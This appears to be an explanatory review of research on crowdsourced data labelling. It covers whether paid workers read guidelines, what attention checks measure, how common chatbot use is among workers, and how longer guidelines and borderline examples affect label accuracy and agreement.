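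The formula gives the accuracy of individual labels, but many requesters collect several labels per item and take the majority. Suppose nine workers label each image, and those who read the guidelines always get wolves right while the others always get them wrong. If 60% of workers read the guidelines, the majority will be right on 73% of the wolves. At 50% it will be right on half of them, and at 40% on 27%. When the share of readers is near one half, losing readers therefore lowers the accuracy of the majority label more than that of individual labels.

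The model fails most clearly when workers look rules up as they need them. A worker who searches the guidelines for "statue" does not have to read the rest, so an extra rule takes her almost no extra time, as long as the search works and her time limit allows it. But she has to realise that she needs a rule before she will search for it. She might stop to check a statue of a dog, but probably not a wolf, because she already knows that a wolf isn't a dog.

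## Do paid workers read the instructions they are given?

Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, tested whether workers read instructions by posting a fake geography quiz on a crowdsourcing platform. The instructions gave a secret answer to enter for all ten questions, and anyone who did so passed. This is a kind of attention check, a question or hidden instruction that only someone who has read the text will answer as asked.

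Rothwell and colleagues ran the versions of the quiz at different times and counted only workers who had not seen the experiment before. One version gave the secret answer in the second paragraph of ordinary-looking instructions. Another opened with a conspicuous warning that workers had to read on or fail, and its instructions did not present the quiz as real. The easiest version gave the answer in the title of the job.

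They offered each version to two groups. Vetted workers had answered at least 100 test questions in earlier jobs and got at least 70% of them right. The unvetted group was open to everyone, so it included a few vetted workers.

| Where the secret answer was | Unvetted workers who passed | Vetted workers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Second paragraph of the instructions | 129 of 509 (25%) | 80 of 297 (27%) |
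| Instructions with a conspicuous warning | 159 of 339 (47%) | 121 of 292 (41%) |
| Title of the job | 187 of 328 (57%) | 114 of 143 (80%) |

The second-paragraph version measures whether workers read ordinary text beyond its opening, and about three quarters apparently did not. The warning version measures whether they notice something that stands out. Rothwell and colleagues conclude from its higher pass rates that about half of workers at least skim the instructions, but some of the increase may have occurred because these instructions no longer looked like those of a normal quiz. The title version tests little more than whether workers look at the job's name before they start.

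### Why a good record didn't help

Vetted workers did significantly better only in the version with the answer in the title. In the other two versions, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that the platform vetted workers on their answers, not on how they reached them. A worker can get 70% of test questions right without reading the instructions if the questions are easy or if she learns the rules from her mistakes. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that experienced workers feel confident enough to start at once, and read only when they can easily see the benefit. The benefit is easy to see when the title contains the answer.

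They also cite psychological research in which people who practise a task gradually learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them do it. If most jobs on a platform are simple and their instructions usually state the obvious, skipping the instructions is a sensible habit, but it leads to mistakes on the occasional job with an unexpected rule.

### How far the quiz can be trusted

Nobody needs instructions to name the capital of Peru, so the workers who skipped them in the geography quiz were not necessarily careless. They might read more before an unfamiliar task. The quiz is probably a better guide to labelling tasks that look self-explanatory than to tasks that workers can see they don't understand. For example, "Is there a dog in this image?" looks self-explanatory, but the car company's rule about wolves is as unexpected as a secret answer.

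Workers may also have planned to learn by trial and error. Those who failed were told that the answers were in the instructions and were encouraged to go back and read them. About 1% disputed their result in writing, and none of their messages suggested that they had gone back. There is no evidence of whether the rest did.

Rothwell and colleagues also raise the possibility that some entries came from automated programs giving random answers. The title version gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, since 43% of unvetted entries failed it. Suppose all of those came from programs, or from people who would have failed any version, and that the second-paragraph version attracted the same proportion of them. Then 44% of the remaining unvetted workers found the answer in the second paragraph (25/57). The same calculation gives 34% for vetted workers (27/80). Even on this generous assumption,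 most of the people who could have found the answer missed it.

The experiment therefore shows that workers may not read instructions even when they are short. Rothwell and colleagues advise requesters to rely on simple tasks and test questions instead, partly because of a separate comparison of two interfaces. But all of their instructions were short, so the results cannot show how many workers would read 5,000 words of instructions, or how much of them they would read.

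### Longer texts have fewer readers

No study appears to have measured how the length of labelling guidelines affects how much of them workers read. The closest experiment was a survey of 4,026 members of a panel that represents the German population, reported in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024). A question midway through the long questionnaire was about a referendum on leaving the European Union. The text above it included an instruction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering.

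Rettig and Blom randomly gave each person one of four versions. The shortest contained only the 58-word request to click on the logo, and 79.4% of people did so. The others placed the request near the end of one, two or four paragraphs of text about the referendum. The pass rate fell to 64.9% with one paragraph, 57.5% with two and 41.1% with four. The four-paragraph version had 347 words, which take about a minute and a half to read.

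The model of when to add a rule assumed that an extra paragraph would cut the share of readers from 60% to 50%. The German results suggest that a loss of this size is realistic, at least for short texts. Extrapolating them to long guidelines would be a mistake, because a straight line through the first and last results reaches zero readers at about 660 words, and some people certainly read longer documents.

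The request was always near the end, so a panellist who read three paragraphs and skipped the fourth failed just like one who read nothing. A worker who read that much of a set of labelling guidelines would still have learned most of the rules. Panellists also had little to lose by skipping the text, since anyone can give an opinion on a referendum without an introduction. Workers may read more if they expect a test or fear that the requester will reject their work, and less if their pay depends on speed.

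People who had been on the panel for four to six years were less likely to pass than new recruits. This fits Rothwell and colleagues' suggestion that people learn to skip with experience.

*Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) provides indirect evidence from a large crowdsourcing marketplace, where tasks with more words on the page did not take workers significantly longer. Jain and colleagues inferred that longer descriptions don't slow workers down. But workers could equally have skipped the extra words, or each could have read the text once and then done so many items that the reading time hardly showed. Workers disagreed less on the longer tasks, which suggests that at least some of them read the text.

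Measuring directly whether workers read their instructions would not be very difficult. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements inside a labelling interface to record what people read while judging which of two texts they preferred. A requester could apply the same method to the guidelines, giving some workers a short version and others a long one.

### People misjudge their own reading

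Workers' own reports of whether they have read the guidelines are not very reliable, though they are much easier to collect than tracking data. Brosnan, Babakhani and Dolnicar (2019), in *I know what you're going to ask me*, tracked people's eyes as they completed a survey. Respondents spent as little as 32% of the time needed to read the instructions, questions and answer options properly. Their attention also declined as the survey went on, and what they said about completing it did not match the eye-tracking data.

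Consent forms produce a similar result. In *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, 38 people spent an average of 26 seconds on an online form of 481 or 554 words. Reading even the shorter version would take two minutes at 240 words a minute. The fastest person spent three seconds. The researchers also asked a larger group whether the form had included a policy on sharing their data, and 36.7% of those whose form included one said they remembered it, compared with 34% of those whose form did not.

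If workers remember rules at that level, requesters learn almost nothing from making them tick a box to confirm that they have read the guidelines. Workers who ask for more detailed instructions may overestimate how much they would read.

### What does failing an attention check mean?

Attention checks avoid this problem because they test what people do, and they catch a fair number of workers with excellent records. *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020) recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95% to decide whether a fact-checking article was relevant to a news headline. The basic instructions were to judge the content's relevance, not its accuracy, and two questions then tested whether workers had understood the task. Of the 260 people who started, 56 (22%) failed.

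Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, accepted only workers with Amazon's "Master" status, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and paid them more than $22 an hour. The workers read an 80- to 124-word description of an imaginary product and answered questions about it. Of 564 workers, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks.

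The failure count probably makes the workers look less attentive than they were. Most of the failures (94) came from an "honesty check", in which workers rated how far they agreed that they had paid enough attention. Anyone who chose less than "strongly agree" failed, so a careful but modest worker would be counted as inattentive. The other two checks were more objective. One used statements with an obvious answer, such as preferring to eat fruit rather than paper, and 31 people failed it. The other was for speed, and 27 people failed it by finishing implausibly fast. At most 58 people, or about 10%, failed at least one of these two checks.

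A failure rate of 10% is far below the 73% of vetted workers who failed the second-paragraph version of the geography quiz, but the two checks are very different. Workers have to look at a survey question to answer it, but they can complete a quiz without looking at its instructions. A worker who passes a check inside the task may still have skipped the guidelines.

Some people also fail a check after reading it thoroughly. Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022), in *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension?*, tracked the eye movements of 21 staff and students at an Australian university during a survey about travel. All of them passed a check that was 11 words long. Six failed a check of 105 words, which ended by telling them to skip the question below it. The eye tracker showed that four of the six had read the text thoroughly.

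One man spent 60 seconds on the instructions and said he had read them twice, but he then ticked the activities from his last holiday, which the instructions had told him not to do. Another said he took the opening, which mentioned "most modern theories", for background information. On average, the people who failed looked at the text for slightly longer than those who passed (23.4 seconds against 21.5), and one person passed after about seven seconds.

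A sample of 21 people is too small for the proportions to mean much, and the long check hid its instruction in a way no sensible requester would. But everyone in the sample had a university degree, so misunderstanding may well be more common among workers in general. Misunderstanding may also explain some of the failures in the geography quiz. Rothwell and colleagues had to discard answers from people whose browsers had translated the page, which suggests that some workers were not comfortable reading English.

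Babakhani and colleagues recommend recording how long people spend on a check as well as whether they pass. Someone who fails after two seconds probably didn't read it, while someone who fails after a minute probably didn't understand it. But time alone is a poor guide. When Rettig and Blom set a minimum reading time of 0.3 seconds per word, 10.2% of their panellists took less time but passed the check, and 6.9% took long enough but failed.

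Before changing the guidelines, a requester needs to know whether workers skipped a rule or read it and got it wrong. If they skipped it, she could cut the text around it or make the rule more conspicuous. She needs to rewrite a rule that they read and got wrong, possibly at greater length.

### Workers who use chatbots

Since late 2022, workers have also been able to hand the whole task to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when asked to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% for another summarising task. Asking workers not to use a chatbot and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved this.

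Summarising is an obvious job to give a chatbot, so these figures probably overstate how often workers use one on other tasks. The best recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly for research, with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

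All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should push the estimate up, but most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the form most labels take. Requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the workers' chats showed that the study had forbidden AI.

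Chatbot use among paid workers differs greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a chatbot for their written answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers inferred chatbot use mainly from copying and pasting. Doubling the survey's length on Prolific did not increase suspected use, but they lengthened only the questionnaire, not the instructions.

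Some respondents may be AI agents, which are programs that can complete a survey on their own. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests for these agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 14% on Clickworker and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people who took the survey in person.

Chatbots make attention checks harder to interpret. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Of the researchers who had expected AI-written answers and taken precautions, 61% had used attention checks. But when Xu and Malkin gave their own comprehension question to three leading chatbots, all three answered it correctly.

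Oddly, the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot did worse on that question than everyone else (67.4% correct against 90.9%). The researchers think these people may have used the chatbot for written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. A check of this kind can still catch careless workers, but a correct answer no longer shows that a person has read the text.

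How a chatbot affects the labels depends on what the worker pastes into it. If she pastes only a post and asks whether it is hateful, the model must label it without the requester's definition of hateful, much like a worker who skipped the guidelines. Pasting the guidelines as well at least supplies that definition. None of these studies recorded how often workers include the guidelines.

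## Does adding more text to the guidelines make labels more accurate?

Reading a rule does not necessarily make workers more accurate, since some would have chosen the right label anyway and others will misapply it. To measure the effect of longer guidelines on accuracy, a requester has to give the same items to two groups of workers, one with a short version and one with a long version.

Comparing different projects doesn't show whether longer guidelines make labels more accurate. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) gives agreement figures for four tasks done by staff from a professional labelling company. On the task with the longest guidelines, 27,529 characters, at least four workers chose the same label for only 44.8% of the items. On a task with 9,236 characters of guidelines, the figure was 86.1%. But items in the first task averaged 2,700 characters, compared with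 160 in the second, so the work was probably harder whatever the guidelines. The other two tasks both had guidelines of around 4,500 characters, yet their figures were 61.1% and 80.1%.

Comparing labels before and after a revision is better, but other things usually change too. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two people with experience teaching English labelled learners' mistakes in three batches. Between batches they discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines. Their agreement rose on every measure, most of all after they rewrote one section, but the discussions may have helped as much as the rewriting. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of outcomes from clinical trials, average kappa was 0.748 under the first version of the guidelines and 0.738 under a substantially updated one, but the second batch of texts came from a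 different collection.

### Longer text and pictures for the same images

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested three versions of labelling guidelines on the same images. They had 864 workers outline the surgical instruments in 234 frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Four labelling companies supplied 156 of the workers, and Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the other 708. Each of these five providers labelled every frame four times under each version of the guidelines, producing 14,040 labelled images.

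| Guidelines | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Positive examples in words and the most common situations |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Fuller descriptions, counterexamples and uncommon cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | The same, with marked-up pictures and further rare cases |

One uncommon case is lettering that covers part of the picture. The minimal version of the guidelines leaves this case out, the extended version describes it, and the third version adds a picture of it.

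The researchers scored each outline by how well it overlapped with an expert's, using a measure called the Dice coefficient:

overlap score = 2 × area inside both outlines / (area of worker's outline + area of expert's outline)

If an instrument covers 1,000 pixels and the worker's outline encloses 1,200, of which 900 are correct, the score is 1,800/2,200, or 0.82. A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0, which the researchers called a severe error, means the two outlines don't overlap, usually because the worker missed the instrument or outlined something else.

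Lengthening the guidelines from 168 words to 446 made no significant difference to label accuracy. Across the five providers, the median change in severe errors was a 0.4% increase, although the number fell by 32% at one provider and rose by 15% at another. The median overlap score did not improve either.

With pictures, severe errors fell at all five providers, by 14% to 52% compared with the extended text (median 34%). Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as badly lit ones or ones with crossed instruments. Once workers had found an instrument, they did not outline it significantly better than workers with the minimal text. The third version therefore helped mainly by getting workers to notice instruments they would otherwise have missed.

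In a separate survey of 298 employees of labelling companies, workers expected both comprehensive text and pictures to improve the labels. They also named poor guidelines as the main cause of problems in their work.

The study can't establish that pictures improve accuracy and words don't, because the version with pictures also had 515 more words than the extended text and covered more rare cases. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. No group received the minimal text with pictures, which would have shown whether workers needed the extra words. Every provider also used the versions in the same order, with the pictures last. Different workers did each round, at least ten days apart, so no worker could improve with practice, but a company's managers might have become more familiar with the job.

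The researchers did not measure whether workers read the slides. Outlining an instrument is also not a subjective task, since careful people who can see the instrument will draw nearly the same outline.

### Company staff and platform workers

Accuracy depended heavily on who did the labelling. With the minimal text, the companies made a median of 307 severe errors on 936 images, while Mechanical Turk workers made 549. The median overlap score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the Mechanical Turk workers. Moving the job from Mechanical Turk to a typical company would have cut severe errors by 44%, whereas giving the Mechanical Turk workers pictures cut them by only 14%. Rädsch and colleagues had accepted only experienced Mechanical Turk workers, with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate. However, these workers used different drawing software from the companies, which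 may explain some of the gap.

Company staff also gained more from the pictures, with a median fall of 34% in severe errors. Reading time may be one reason. At 240 words a minute, the 961-word version takes four minutes to read. A company worker could spread that over 72 images, but a Mechanical Turk worker labelled only four, so careful reading would have added a minute per image.

The extended text, however, improved neither group's accuracy much, if at all. Full-time employees with 72 images to label had much better reasons to read it than platform workers did, so skimming is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

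### Rules that workers could not have guessed

In another experiment, much less text made a clear difference. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 workers on Prolific judge whether a wheelchair user could get through the entrances in 100 photographs. Each worker received one of three versions of the guidelines at random.

The shortest version, at 15 words, required only that wheelchair users could enter without another person's help. The second, at 33 words, ruled out steps, allowed a small doorstep if technically necessary, and required ramps to be safe and easy to use. The full rules, at 73 words, also explained how to tell a doorstep from a stair by eye and required ramps to have a handrail.

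Average accuracy was 74.9% with the shortest version (15 words), 76.8% with the second (33 words) and 85.6% with the full rules. The second version gained only about two percentage points, perhaps because most workers already assumed that steps were a problem and that ramps should be safe. The handrail rule is harder to guess, because someone who sees a gentle ramp without a handrail would naturally call the entrance accessible.

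One of the researchers had set the correct labels by applying the full rules, so workers with the shorter versions were marked wrong for breaking a rule they hadn't been shown. The experiment therefore shows that workers applied the requester's rule more often when they had it, which is what a requester wants to know. It doesn't show that the full rules made anyone better at judging wheelchair access. Accuracy rose most on entrances with barriers, from 60% under the shortest version to 76% under the full rules.

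The text stayed on the screen with every photograph, so these workers could hardly avoid it. Those with the full rules took 2.95 seconds per image and those with the shortest version took 2.56, a difference of about 40 seconds over 100 images.

Extra text had a much smaller effect in *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching*. The study randomly assigned workers to receive basic instructions alone, with written examples, or with both the examples and an infographic. The 204 workers who had passed its comprehension test judged whether the fact-check was relevant to the news headline in each of eight pairs about immigration.

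Workers with the basic instructions labelled an average of 4.7 of the eight pairs correctly. The group with examples and the group with the infographic each averaged about 5.1, and neither gain was significant at the 5% level. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the infographic group, the results are compatible with no gain or with a gain of up to about 11 percentage points.

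The averages also combine gains on some pairs with losses on others. On one pair, accuracy rose from 37% with the basic instructions to 66% with examples, while on another it fell from 91% to 84%. The answer key may be part of the problem. Three of the researchers set it by discussing each pair at length and taking a majority vote when they could not agree. If the people who defined relevance disagreed, workers probably could not learn from a few examples what counted as relevant.

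Small gains matter more when a requester takes the majority label. In the study's results table, the majority label was right for four of the eight pairs in the group with basic instructions, five in the group with examples and seven in the infographic group. Some of these majorities were only 51% or 52%, so a repeat of the study could easily produce different counts.

The study also reports that the extra material raised workers' confidence by almost a full point on a five-point scale, which would be worrying because they were not clearly more accurate. But the reported direction may be wrong. The paper describes the scale as running from "Extremely confident" to "Not confident at all", and the basic group averaged only 1.4. If 1 stood for extremely confident, the extra material made workers less confident.

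Examples can work better if they come from the items that confuse workers. In an experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, clarified examples of ambiguous images improved accuracy.

### Clearer guidelines and higher agreement

The most striking gain from rewriting guidelines is in agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 passages of advice that officials gave to American leaders during Cold War crises. Each passage was labelled as mainly about the adversary's politics and will to fight, or mainly about military matters. One passage, which warned that foreign military aid passing through Zaire could provoke attacks from Angola, was hard to label because it concerned both weapons and the other side's intentions.

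With the first guidelines, agreement among the three coders was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha. One of them then wrote a revised version, which the paper describes as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same passages again, agreement rose to 0.64.

This is a large increase, but the coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students in political science or public policy. They knew the purpose of the exercise, one of them had written the new rules, and all of them had seen the passages once before. Paid workers reading the guidelines for the first time might not improve as much.

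It is also unclear what changed in the text. The paper's appendix prints both versions, and their definitions and rules are the same. The only substantial addition in the revised version is four example passages, two military and two political. Either these examples produced the improvement, or the appendix prints the wrong text for the first version. The second is quite likely, because the researchers limited each rule in their first versions to ten words, and the printed rules for this task are far longer.

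Nakamura and colleagues compared the three coders' labels with those from the original study to check whether agreement had risen only because all three had adopted the same wrong interpretation. Under the revised guidelines, the coders disagreed with the original labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so there is no sign that they had converged on a different reading of the task.

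They also ran a small randomised test with paid workers on CloudResearch Connect. Ten workers used the first version and twelve used the revised one to label the same 20 passages, half of them chosen because language models had disagreed about them. Two labels picked at random for the same passage differed 42% of the time with the first version and 29% with the revised one. Workers using the revised version also matched the three coders' labels more often, on 66% of comparisons instead of 60%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

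The fall in disagreement was statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the test suggests, because the test treated the 20 passages as the sample when the researchers had randomised the 22 workers. With groups this small, two or three careless workers in one group could account for much of the difference.

### Language models with the same guidelines

Nakamura and colleagues gave the same guidelines to 13 language models. A model processes the whole prompt, so these results help to separate the value of a rule from the problem of workers skimming.

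With the revised guidelines, most of the recent models agreed more closely with the human coders on the Cold War passages. Several reached an agreement of 0.54 to 0.64, nearly as high as the coders' agreement with one another. But two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Longer guidelines can therefore lower performance even when nobody skims, if the labeller can't apply them consistently.

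In a second test, the researchers tried to find which parts of the text were useful. They divided their guidelines for 14 political science tasks into six components and tried all 64 combinations on seven models. The table shows how much each component was associated with higher agreement with the three human coders.

| Component | Gain in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rules for yes, no and borderline cases | 3.1 |
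| Keywords and related expressions | 1.6 |
| The role the model should adopt | 1.3 |
| Definition of the category | 0.6 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.6 |
| Summary of the original study and its data | 0.3 |

The summary was usually the longest component, at up to five sentences, but it produced almost no gain. The rules produced the largest gain and took up only about 30 words in most tasks. All the gains were small, however. The seven models tested were open models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones may respond differently.

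Across the 14 tasks, the models generally agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the coders averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had trouble with the texts that divided the coders. On the seven higher-agreement tasks, they matched a coder's label 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

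Models did better than people at sorting reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories using detailed guidelines. Most categories had a definition, notes on what to exclude and worked examples. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreements of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original study's labels, while the three human coders averaged 0.46. The coders had no training or practice, so their score doesn't show what a professional team could do. But the result suggests that people who are trying to follow detailed guidelines can still find them hard to apply.

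### Why the experiments disagree

Together, the results suggest that added text helps workers who don't know where the requester draws the line, but does little for those who can't see the object they are meant to label. Workers labelling the surgical frames mostly went wrong by missing instruments. A sentence about poor lighting does not make a dark instrument easier to spot, though a picture of one might. By contrast, workers could not have worked out the handrail rule by looking more closely at the ramp. Wu and Quinn's small experiment on Mechanical Turk is consistent with this, since the versions that did best seemed to be those that reminded workers of a step many had forgotten.

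The researchers picked about 100 of the 234 surgical frames by hand for difficulties such as blur, crossing instruments or lettering over the picture. Workers therefore had plenty of chances to use the extended text's advice on uncommon cases. The text still failed, so either the workers didn't read it or it didn't help them.

None of these experiments measured how much of the guidelines people read, so skimming could explain part of the conflict between their results. The clearest gain in accuracy from text alone came from the 73 words that workers saw beside every photograph, and the largest gain in agreement came from researchers who had good reason to study their own guidelines. But workers in the claim-matching study gained little from the examples, even though they had all passed a comprehension test. The language models' results also suggest that extra text can be nearly useless even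 to a labeller that doesn't skip it.

More skilled workers make fewer mistakes, but they can't supply a decision that the requester has left out. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates to label texts from two of the tasks, in their own areas of expertise. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the language models also agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. With two possible labels, coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. On texts like these, a clearer rule would probably improve agreement more than a better-qualified worker would. The surgical images, by contrast, had correct answers, and company staff were much better at finding them.

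Whether longer guidelines seem to help also depends on whether the outcome is agreement or accuracy. In the claim-matching study, giving workers examples raised average accuracy slightly but lowered agreement from 0.23 to 0.15. Among the paid workers who labelled the Cold War passages, disagreement fell sharply but the match with the coders' labels improved only slightly. A requester who looked only at agreement would have rejected the longer guidelines in the first study and welcomed them in the second. Yet the estimated gain in correct labels was about the same in both, at four to six percentage points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

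All of these experiments used fairly short guidelines. The longest version in the surgical study had fewer than 1,000 words, and a worker may remember most of the rules in a text of that length. The experiments therefore can't show whether adding text to a manual of ten or fifty pages still improves labels.

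## Which borderline cases should be given as examples, and how are they found?

Each example makes the guidelines longer, so a requester can include only some of the borderline cases. She first has to find them, which is hard to do alone because she already knows what she means by her own question. Pradhan and colleagues therefore paid workers to look for images that made the question "Is there a dog in this image?" hard to answer.

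### Searching for ambiguous dogs

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the question and searched Google Images for a picture for which the answer was unclear. They tagged each picture with a short name for the problem, such as "toy dog". The researchers, acting as the requester, then chose pictures to use and marked each one as a yes or a no. Software added these pictures to the guidelines, which other workers used to label images.

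The request for ambiguous pictures was unclear in early trials. Some workers sent pictures that were puzzling in general but unrelated to the question, and others sent more pictures of the researchers' own example. One sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the reality show star Dog the Bounty Hunter.

After clarifying the request, Pradhan and colleagues collected 15 pictures from workers who saw only the researchers' example. Nine fitted the request, and four were useful. They collected another 15 from workers who could also see what earlier workers had found, and of these, 14 fitted the request and five were useful. Seeing other workers' pictures seems to have prevented misunderstandings, but it produced only one more useful case.

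### Five versions of the guidelines

Pradhan and colleagues then tested whether such cases improve labels. They collected 40 images, from ordinary dogs and aeroplanes to robots, cartoons and dog-shaped clouds, and wrote three questions with two possible meanings each, which gave six tasks. Workers saw the question alone or with one of four additions: random examples, ambiguous images, the tags for those images, or both the images and their tags. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the intended meaning.

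| Question and what counts as a yes | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: the same, plus wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: wolves and similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
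| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Each worker labelled ten images. Pradhan and colleagues report nine workers per version, but their breakdown by type of image fits nine labels for each of the 40 images, which would take 36 workers.

Ambiguous images worked better as examples than random ones on five of the six tasks. The exception was the task in which "toy dog" meant a plaything. Most people would assume this anyway, and workers were 93% accurate without any help. On the task where wolves counted as dogs, ambiguous examples did better than random ones by 23 points, and random examples did worse than none. A requester who is short of space can therefore choose examples that contradict what workers already think over ones that confirm it.

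Tags beat images on all six tasks, by between 1 and 11 points, and adding the images to the tags helped on only two. Tags are also short, at a few words each. Where wolves and foxes counted as dogs, workers labelled those animals correctly 44% of the time with the images and 74% with the tags. A wolf among the accepted pictures can easily pass for a dog, so some workers may not have noticed that it was a wolf. Pictures did reduce errors when workers outlined surgical instruments, but those workers had trouble seeing the instruments, whereas most people know what a statue looks like.

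Workers also applied rulings to related cases. On the same task, they saw that a robot dog did not count as a dog, but they saw no ruling on stuffed toys. Their accuracy on stuffed toys was 22% with random examples and 100% with the ambiguous images. On dog-shaped objects, which the examples also left out, accuracy rose from 59% to 100%. The guidelines may therefore not need a separate line for every kind of imitation dog.

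But workers who saw the rulings were less accurate on a group of images that Pradhan and colleagues call "unseen ambiguity", which by elimination must be pictures such as hot dogs and the written word "dog". Accuracy on this group was 89% with the question alone, 76% with ambiguous images and 80% with tags. Accuracy on ordinary dogs also fell, from 100% to 96% with images and 91% with tags. Workers who learn that the requester means something unusual by "dog" may doubt the easy cases. These figures rest on a handful of images, but a requester who leaves out a related case should still check how workers label it.

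When the examples were random, the majority of workers got most ambiguous images wrong in two of the tasks. Accuracy on those images was 42% in both tasks, compared with 99% and 87% on the unambiguous ones, so the requester would have done better to write a short rule than to add workers.

When wolves counted as dogs and the examples were random, 85% of the labels for wolves and similar animals were wrong, so the workers largely agreed with one another. A requester who looked for borderline cases by searching for disagreement could easily have missed the wolves.

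The study is too small to settle close comparisons. One or two workers could account for a difference of two points between tags and images, though probably not for the 23-point gain on the wolf task. The set-up also favoured the examples. Eight of the 11 types of image in the test were borderline, and some test images came from the same search that produced the examples. If borderline images make up 2% of an ordinary collection, a gain of 50 points on them raises overall accuracy by only one point. The experiment also provides little evidence about subjective tasks, where workers may object to a label on moral grounds.

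### Checking a draft and trying it out

Software can check draft guidelines for confusing wording before any worker sees them. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) tested a program that flags wording such as a number without a unit or a name that several people share. Twenty people with no experience of designing tasks for workers each wrote instructions for three web searches. The program issued 330 warnings, and the writers found 154 (47%) useful, including 12 of the 15 about missing units in the answers but only one of the 14 about contradictions.

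The writers then revised their instructions, and 439 Mechanical Turk workers used either the old or the new ones. The odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions, which would raise a score of 60% correct to about 70%. Manam and colleagues describe the result as "1.58 times more accurate", which would mean a rise from 60% to 95%. Some of the gain may have come from the writers rereading their instructions, because no group revised its instructions without the warnings.

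A program of this kind would probably find nothing wrong with "Is there a dog in this image?", because the question seems clear until someone has to label a picture of a wolf. The requester has to try the guidelines on real items to find such cases.

The simplest way to find borderline cases is a small pilot. *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) proposed that three to seven workers try every new task on a few items and comment on it before the requester posts the rest. Seven experienced requesters tested the idea on three tasks. In one, workers labelled websites as for legalising marijuana, against it or neither. A borderline case was a newspaper's neutral report of a court decision in favour of legalisation.

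The researchers randomly assigned workers to the original or the revised version. The requesters then compared pairs of results without knowing which version each came from, and preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times. The pilot therefore produced results the requesters liked better, but the comparison did not measure how many more labels were correct. The statistical test also treated the 82 choices as independent, although only seven people made them.

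The interface and accessibility accounted for 49% of the workers' comments. A small pilot is good for finding faults that affect every item, such as a broken button, but it can easily miss a rare borderline case. Suppose wolves appear in 2% of the images. If five workers try the same ten images, the chance that the pilot includes a wolf is only 18%. If each worker gets ten different images, the chance rises to 64%.

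### Letting workers report problems

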